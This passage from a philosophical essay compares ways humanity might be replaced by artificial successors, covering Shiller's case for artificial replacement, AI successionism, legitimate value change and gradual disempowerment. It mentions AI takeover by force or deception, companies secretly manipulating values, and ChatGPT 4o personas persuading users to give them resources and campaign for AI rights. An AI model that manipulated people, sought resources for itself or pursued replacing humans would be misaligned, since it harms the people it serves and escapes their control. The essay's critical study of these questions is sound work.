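| Conservation account | Best, if people keep what is valuable | As good as Choice, if people keep as much | Depends on what the conquerors destroy | Usually worst |
| Historical principle | Just, if the consent is valid | Unjust | Unjust | Just, if it wrongs nobody |

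The first three views rank the routes equally because their formulas use only welfare levels, which are the same on every route. Anyone who still thinks Force is worse than Choice has to appeal to what happened along the way. That judgment is hard to give up because the gains that offset the victims' losses go to other people.

On the conservation account, the ranking depends on how much of value people fail to keep. Suppose human culture is worth 10 points, and each failure to preserve part of it lowers the score by half the value lost. If people let 2 points' worth lapse in both Choice and Deception, conquerors destroy 6 in Force, and all 10 are lost in Fresh Start, then Choice and Deception each score 18, Force scores 16 and Fresh Start scores 14. A conquest that spares half the libraries would therefore rank above a peaceful ending that leaves them all to rot.

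Few people would accept that ranking as the whole truth, and Masny doesn't have to. The account builds on the idea that deceit and injustice also make a world worse, so a defender can subtract points for them too. With penalties of 3 for the lies and 5 for the violence, Deception scores 15 and Force scores 11, which puts Force below Fresh Start. The figures are arbitrary, but some penalty of this kind is necessary because conservation alone doesn't distinguish Choice from Deception.

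Masny counts only losses for which some agent is responsible. Machines that burn a library can therefore be at fault if they are agents. In Fresh Start, the responsible agents are the last humans, who could have raised children or taught the machines.

Fresh Start is also the route where a historical principle about justice differs most from a wider concern with connections. It need not involve any injustice, but nothing humans worked on contributes to what comes next. People who care whether later minds build on earlier work will rank it below Choice even if nobody has a complaint.

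### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The two differ much as dying differs from being dead.

Some philosophers think that only the process of going extinct can be bad. Torres broadly agrees, and calls such positions equivalence views because, under them, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think that the absence of humanity afterwards is a further loss, such as of future happiness, art or knowledge. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be an improvement, although most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

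These positions usually concern a future without successors. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, but his reason, the loss of future happiness, wouldn't apply to Fresh Start if the machines were as happy as the humans they replaced. The remaining loss would be of particular people, traditions and unfinished work.

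An equivalence view implies that Force is terrible and that Choice and Fresh Start are unobjectionable. Deception is a harder case. On the view that only suffering and early death are bad, there is nothing bad about Deception if the lies cause neither.

Finneron-Burns's contractualist approach can do better here. Contractualists think an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In 2017 she examined four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She concluded that only the last two count, because people who never exist can't object to anything. On this approach, extinction isn't wrong if it has no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time. The victims of Deception could reasonably object to a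 principle that lets companies manipulate them, even if the manipulation never hurts, so a contractualist can condemn the lies as well as the violence.

The approach offers no objection to Fresh Start if everyone alive is content, however much of the past disappears. Some readers will see this as a reason to reject the approach, while others will think it is right to put living people ahead of preserving the past.

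Whether these routes count as extinction depends on definitions. Torres points out that "human extinction" can have several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the best future, and Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what "humanity" means. If it means the species *Homo sapiens*, all four routes end in extinction. If it includes any descendants with comparable moral standing, Choice and Deception don't, and Force may not either, if machines count as descendants of their builders. Two people who both say they want to prevent extinction may therefore disagree about all four. The victims of Force die whether or not their killers count as human.

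### Arguments for artificial successors

Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity, including consciousness and love, and without human vices such as cruelty. Because resources are limited, every human life uses land and energy that could support an artificial being with a better life. For example, if 100 units of resources can support either ten humans with 60 units of welfare each or twenty artificial beings with 90 each, total welfare is 600 with the humans and 1,800 with the artificial beings.

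To turn these totals into a reason for action, Shiller starts with a principle that most people accept: it is wrong to benefit ourselves when the loss to future generations is far greater, even if our choice also affects who will exist. This explains why it is wrong to heat the planet for profit. Shiller then argues that people should also greatly improve the future when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. If every available policy leads to different future people, making the future worse must be wrong because it means choosing a worse future over a better one, not because it harms particular individuals. This also gives people a reason to choose the better future.

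A critic could say that people have a duty not to turn history downwards but no duty to turn it upwards. Shiller replies that this distinction requires a course that history would take whatever people chose, and there may be no such course when the future depends so heavily on the choice. If he is right, the continuation of the human species isn't a neutral default that replacement would depart from.

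Shiller rules out force and doesn't propose that anyone commit suicide. Humans could raise artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. Nobody would have to give up having natural children, and Shiller calls replacement the good and decent thing to do without claiming that it is obligatory. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring.

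These limits don't follow from the argument about benefits. In the example, completing the replacement one generation sooner adds 1,200 units of welfare. If force achieved this but deprived the people alive of 1,000 units, there would still be a net gain of 200. If people would otherwise refuse to be replaced at all, the gain from forcing them would be far larger. Shiller needs a separate reason to rule out force, and mentions a plausible one, the right to reproductive autonomy. But then the case for artificial successors already depends on a limit that can't be derived from total welfare.

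Shiller also considers whether humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity. One reply is that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and another is that small communities of humans could survive as a token. A few villages might be enough to preserve the species, but not most of what humans have made, because orchestras, laboratories and several thousand languages need large numbers of people.

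Shiller ends the paper by inviting sceptics to read it as a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion is a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that people can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, deny that people owe much to the future, or find something valuable and irreplaceable in humans. Shiller suggests that naturalness might be such a value but dismisses the idea as ad hoc, and compares attachment to one's own species with bias towards one's own race or sex.

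That comparison is fair to someone who thinks humans matter more than equally capable machines, but less fair to someone who shares Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things. Someone with that bias can agree that the machines' lives would be just as good and still think something would be lost if humanity were replaced.

Other supporters of succession describe artificial minds as children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* popularised this comparison. Moravec considers future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". The computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly says that people guide and teach their children without treating them as machines to control.

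The comparison to children inheriting from their parents suits Choice much better than Fresh Start, because the parents raised the children who inherit from them. It doesn't support Force, since children have no right to take their parents' house while the parents still live in it. Even when the replacement is peaceful, the comparison proves less than its supporters want, because children can usually flourish without their parents' species disappearing.

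Some supporters of replacing humanity set limits on how it happens. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Daniel Faggella and others explicitly oppose tormenting and destroying humans but are open to digital species replacing them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records four speakers who argue that AI could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy to other parts of space. Two argue that spreading life with AI reduces the risk of extinction, for instance by leaving human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

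A time capsule differs from a legacy because it could preserve a recipe, a score or a genome without anyone cooking the recipe, playing the score or growing up from the genome. On the conservation account, a capsule that nobody opens would therefore do little to make Fresh Start better. If successors opened it and took up the work, Fresh Start would become a different route.

### Arguments against succession

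Kulveit's essay is mainly about why ideas such as Moravec's spread. Kulveit suggests that they relieve the discomfort of people who build AI despite knowing the dangers, by letting them see themselves as heroes. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. The appendix does offer some direct arguments, several of which concern how an outcome is reached.

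Most people want their children to inherit the future, so *The Memetics of AI Successionism* concludes that the main ways to replace humanity are "force or trickery", neither of which would make it right. These correspond to Force and Deception. Shiller's gradual decline in births is a third way, but an unlikely one if most people want human descendants.

Kulveit also accuses supporters of defending a modest claim, that some succession may one day be desirable, and then concluding something much bolder, that whatever succession is likely to happen is good. A much wiser humanity might decide after reflection to hand over to its successors, which would be very different from a handover that results from competition nobody controls. Kulveit therefore rules out most of the ways succession could happen soon, but not succession itself.

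*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) makes the opposite kind of objection, arguing that artificial systems are inherently unable to understand fear, joy, suffering and love, so they can't develop meaningful ethical systems and shouldn't lead. If so, no successor of this kind could be equally good, and the four-way comparison never arises. But the argument concerns only what the successors are like. If the paper is wrong about that, it gives no reason to object to any route, including Force.

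*Eigenism* (2026) combines both kinds of objection. It argues that utilitarianism tempts people to replace humanity with a larger number of contented digital minds. In response, it uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to give more weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the group across every possible order in which the members could join. If only one person can do a job worth 10, that person's Shapley value is 10, but if any one of ten identical agents can do it, each has a value of 1.

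This gives a reason not to swap varied people for identical machines. But it protects humans only as long as they contribute something that machines can't, and the same measure would rank a highly original machine above an ordinary person. The measure also isn't historical in Nozick's sense, because it averages over all possible orders of arrival, so the order in which members actually arrived makes no difference.

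*Eigenism* makes a separate objection to the route by which humanity is replaced. It contrasts rapid replacement, in which people fill the world with interchangeable and disconnected AI agents, with a deliberate process of integrating new minds into society. It proposes restricting the autonomy of AIs until they have been through that process. This is close to the view that inheritance matters, since a mind that has joined a society has learned something from it.

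The dispute has spread beyond specialists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

Choice and Deception end with the same people holding the same values, so if Deception is worse, it must be because of how they came to hold those values. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that human values can change, that some changes are problematic while others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence which changes occur. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones.

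For Ammann, whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. It depends especially on how far people direct the change themselves and can stop or redirect it. The residents of two towns might both come to prefer the company of machines to having children. In one town, people try living with machines, argue about it, and sometimes change their minds. In the other, a company secretly designs its products to make people uneasy around babies. Only the residents of the first town had much say in what they came to prefer.

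Asking the residents afterwards whether they are happy with the change wouldn't settle whether it was legitimate. People in the second town would say yes, but the products would have led them to say so whether or not the change was good for them. The same doubt applies more weakly to Choice, because each generation judges the latest change with values that earlier changes helped to form.

Kulveit raises a related worry about persuasion in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, using the example of ChatGPT 4o, some of whose personas persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will be more persuasive, whether or not they understand ethics any better. Widespread agreement that AIs should inherit the world would then be weak evidence that they should, particularly if the AIs had done most of the arguing.

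A change can be legitimate even if it can't be undone. Becoming a parent is irreversible and changes what people value, yet most people who choose it aren't wronged by it. It seems more important that people know a step is irreversible before they take it, and that they can refuse the next one.

Ammann's other concern, that someone might block legitimate changes, matters just as much for a long history. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher observes that earlier generations held moral beliefs that now look bigoted, and would probably find many present beliefs abhorrent. Most societies long treated women and enslaved people as morally inferior. Present values may also be wrong, so fixing them permanently could prevent moral progress. Danaher adds that even people who are sure their values are right have a reason to study how values might change, because they may want to protect their own.

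Changing values also make it harder to say that the successor civilisation is "equally good". The first generation might value family life most and the last one mathematics, and each would then rank its own civilisation higher. Comparing them requires a standard that isn't just one generation's own. Someone who thinks there is no such standard can't set up the example as described, and may be able to judge only the process of change.

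### When every generation approves its own step

Every generation in Choice could approve the change it makes even though the first would have rejected the result. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how different people are from humans today, and each generation approves only changes of up to one point from its own position. The generations can then move from 0 to 10 in ten steps, each approved by the generation that makes it, although the first generation would have rejected even a direct move to 2.

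Nozick held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. His rule implies that this outcome is legitimate if every step toward it was just. If Ana sells a bowl to Ben and Ben gives it to Cara, the bowl belongs to Cara, even if Ana dislikes her. Likewise, the first generation's disapproval doesn't show that anything went wrong, because that generation never owned its descendants.

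But approval doesn't pass down a chain the way ownership does. Cara's title to the bowl is as good as Ana's was, and a hundred more owners wouldn't weaken it. Resemblance, however, can fade. If each generation keeps 95% of what it inherits and never recovers the rest, less than half of the original remains after 14 generations and about 8% after 50.

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) studies such chains in general. It covers modified AI systems as well as institutional, legal and biological lineages, and leaves open which characteristic is supposed to carry over. In this framework, the effect of a series of transformations is the effect of applying its steps in order. Treating a particular successor as having the characteristic is a separate decision, which the paper calls a governance act. Applied to Choice, this suggests that fifty careful steps might preserve a legal title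 completely and a culture hardly at all. Someone would still have to decide whether to call the fiftieth generation "humanity".

Children are a more serious problem for the claim that every step is just. A generation that alters its children's minds is also choosing for people who can't agree beforehand, and whose later approval may be a product of the alteration. Parents already choose their children's language, schooling and often religion, so a lack of consent doesn't automatically make a step unjust. But a child who grows up able to question the choice has a much better claim to have accepted it than one whose parents removed the capacity for doubt.

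Two histories show why approval at each step isn't enough. One starts with a slave-owning society and reaches equality after ten generations. The other starts with equality and ends in a caste system in which even the lowest caste is content. In both, those who hold power at each stage approve the next step, but those who held it at the start would have been appalled by the result.

Both results would be legitimate if approval at each step were enough, and neither would be if the founders had a veto. Most people want to welcome the first result and reject the second, so they need another test. They could judge the results directly, or ask whether people without power had a say and whether the lowest caste ever had a chance to hear the case against its position.

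In Choice the result is good by assumption, so the first generation's horror may only show that its judgment was mistaken. Its reasons for objecting would matter more than the objection itself. An objection based on prejudice deserves little weight, but one based on knowledge of something valuable that later generations have forgotten may deserve a great deal.

### Changes that nobody chose

Real changes may not fit any of the four routes. In a 2025 paper, Kulveit and several co-authors describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which employers replace workers with AI, governments come to depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes, and machines produce more of the culture people consume. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people. As that need declines, people may lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

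This process need not involve force or trickery, though Kulveit's own later essay calls these the main paths to succession. *Eigenism* likewise warns that replacement may happen because people stand by while economic forces erode their influence. Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) raises the concern that many people are growing used to the push to digitise everything, including humanity itself. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Even if every developer has that aim, the combined effect of their tools could be different.

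Nozick's rule seems to permit such a drift, since each purchase and each dismissal may be within someone's rights. That counts against relying on the rule alone, because people who agree to separate bargains haven't thereby agreed to their combined result, especially if they couldn't foresee it. People can also get used to a change without consenting to it. The drift is more like Choice if people can see where it is heading and have institutions through which they could stop it. Without those, it is as gradual as Choice but gives people little of the same freedom.

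The conservation account can still condemn a drift that violates no rights, if people let valuable practices lapse through inattention.

### Whether anyone can consent for humanity

A voluntary replacement would need everyone's agreement, which is practically impossible to get. If one person in a million objected, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 objectors. Either they remain human and the replacement isn't complete by 2500, or someone overrides them and the route isn't Choice. A plan that guarantees the result therefore has to include some way of dealing with people who refuse.

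Majorities make binding decisions about shared matters such as taxes and public land, but few people think a majority has the right to stop a minority from having children. A voluntary succession would therefore probably leave some humans behind, as Shiller's proposal allows, and the majority would have to decide how much land and energy to leave them. If it left them too little to live on, their right to refuse would do little to protect them.

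*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people alive now have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans and against their ancestors' wishes. As it stands, this argument also counts against preventing succession, because that decision also determines who will exist, and the artificial minds it would prevent can't vote any more than unborn humans can. Ancestors' wishes aren't a reliable guide either, since many ancestors would have wanted their descendants to keep a particular king or religion.

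Kulveit's stronger argument is that people understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that, in replacing humanity, they might irreversibly destroy something they hadn't recognised. Individual humans and humanity as a whole could become much wiser, and Kulveit thinks the decision is best left to those wiser humans. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone consents. Even an additive theorist could accept it as a reason for delay, because a mistake about whether machines are conscious could leave a future with no welfare at all.

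Handing AIs humanity's ability to set its own goals is especially hard to justify by consent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that an ideology in favour of doing this may gain support. A generation might adopt it freely and by a large majority, but later generations would have no chance to reconsider, so the series of free choices would end. People can consent to an irreversible operation on themselves, but that doesn't give them the authority to take the same choice away from their great-grandchildren.

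### Speed by itself

Many people would prefer a gradual transformation to a sudden one, but speed tends to affect other things that matter. If the new civilisation can cure fatal diseases, some people will die during a slow transition who would have survived a fast one. But slow changes are usually easier to reverse, and they give people more time to retrain or grieve. To test whether speed matters in itself, suppose that a slow route and a fast one involve the same deaths, the same opportunities to turn back, and the same difficulty adjusting. Welfare is 5 in every period on both routes, and only the share of successors in the population differs.

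| Route | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The endpoint, additive and shape views all imply that these routes are equally good, because every welfare level is 5. The conservation account implies the same if people keep the same things on both routes, and historical principles do too if everyone's consent is equally valid.

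A theory that valued slowness itself would need a different formula. It could measure each change in quarters of the population and subtract the square of that number. The slow route would then lose 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and the fast route 4² = 16. None of the philosophers discussed here defends such a rule, and there is little reason to accept it. It is hard to see why the history of mayfly generations that never meet would be better if they differed by small steps instead of one large one.

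The best argument for slowness is that people might survive a slow transformation but not a fast one. On Parfit's account of personal identity, people survive over time through overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Someone who changed a little each year might therefore live to become something quite unlike a human, whereas a machine that replaced all of their memories and character overnight might kill them. But on this argument, slowness matters only because it lets people survive, so there is no reason to prefer the slow route when the same deaths occur on both, as the comparison assumes.

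The same is largely true of the other advantages of a slow transition. One civilisation might debate its future for three centuries, teach its successors its languages and crafts, finish the work it most wants to finish, and then complete the change within a year. Another might drift for three centuries and realise what it has lost only after the last fluent speakers and skilled teachers are dead. The first transition is far quicker, yet it seems better in nearly every way that people who favour slowness care about.

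Slowness can even make things worse, because people may not notice a gradual loss, as in Lost Equality. The Agricultural Revolution, which Masny lists with the Industrial and Information Revolutions among humanity's great leaps, began around 12,000 years ago and took thousands of years to spread. Early farmers still had little control over it, because no generation saw enough of the process to choose or refuse it as a whole. The internet spread over a few decades, so people who lived through the change could at least compare life before and after.

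*Eigenism* likewise objects to rapid replacement mostly because of the disconnection it would cause. If new minds could join a society and learn from it in one year, there would be much less reason to hold them back for fifty, and fifty years wouldn't be enough if they still couldn't do so by then.

Outside the example, delay usually does harm. Suppose a new medical technology would save a million lives a year but would also speed up a transformation that people haven't yet thought through. A ten-year delay for public argument might be justified, despite the ten million deaths, if it prevented an irreversible mistake. But if nobody used that time to deliberate, teach or finish anything, just as many people would die without anyone being better prepared.
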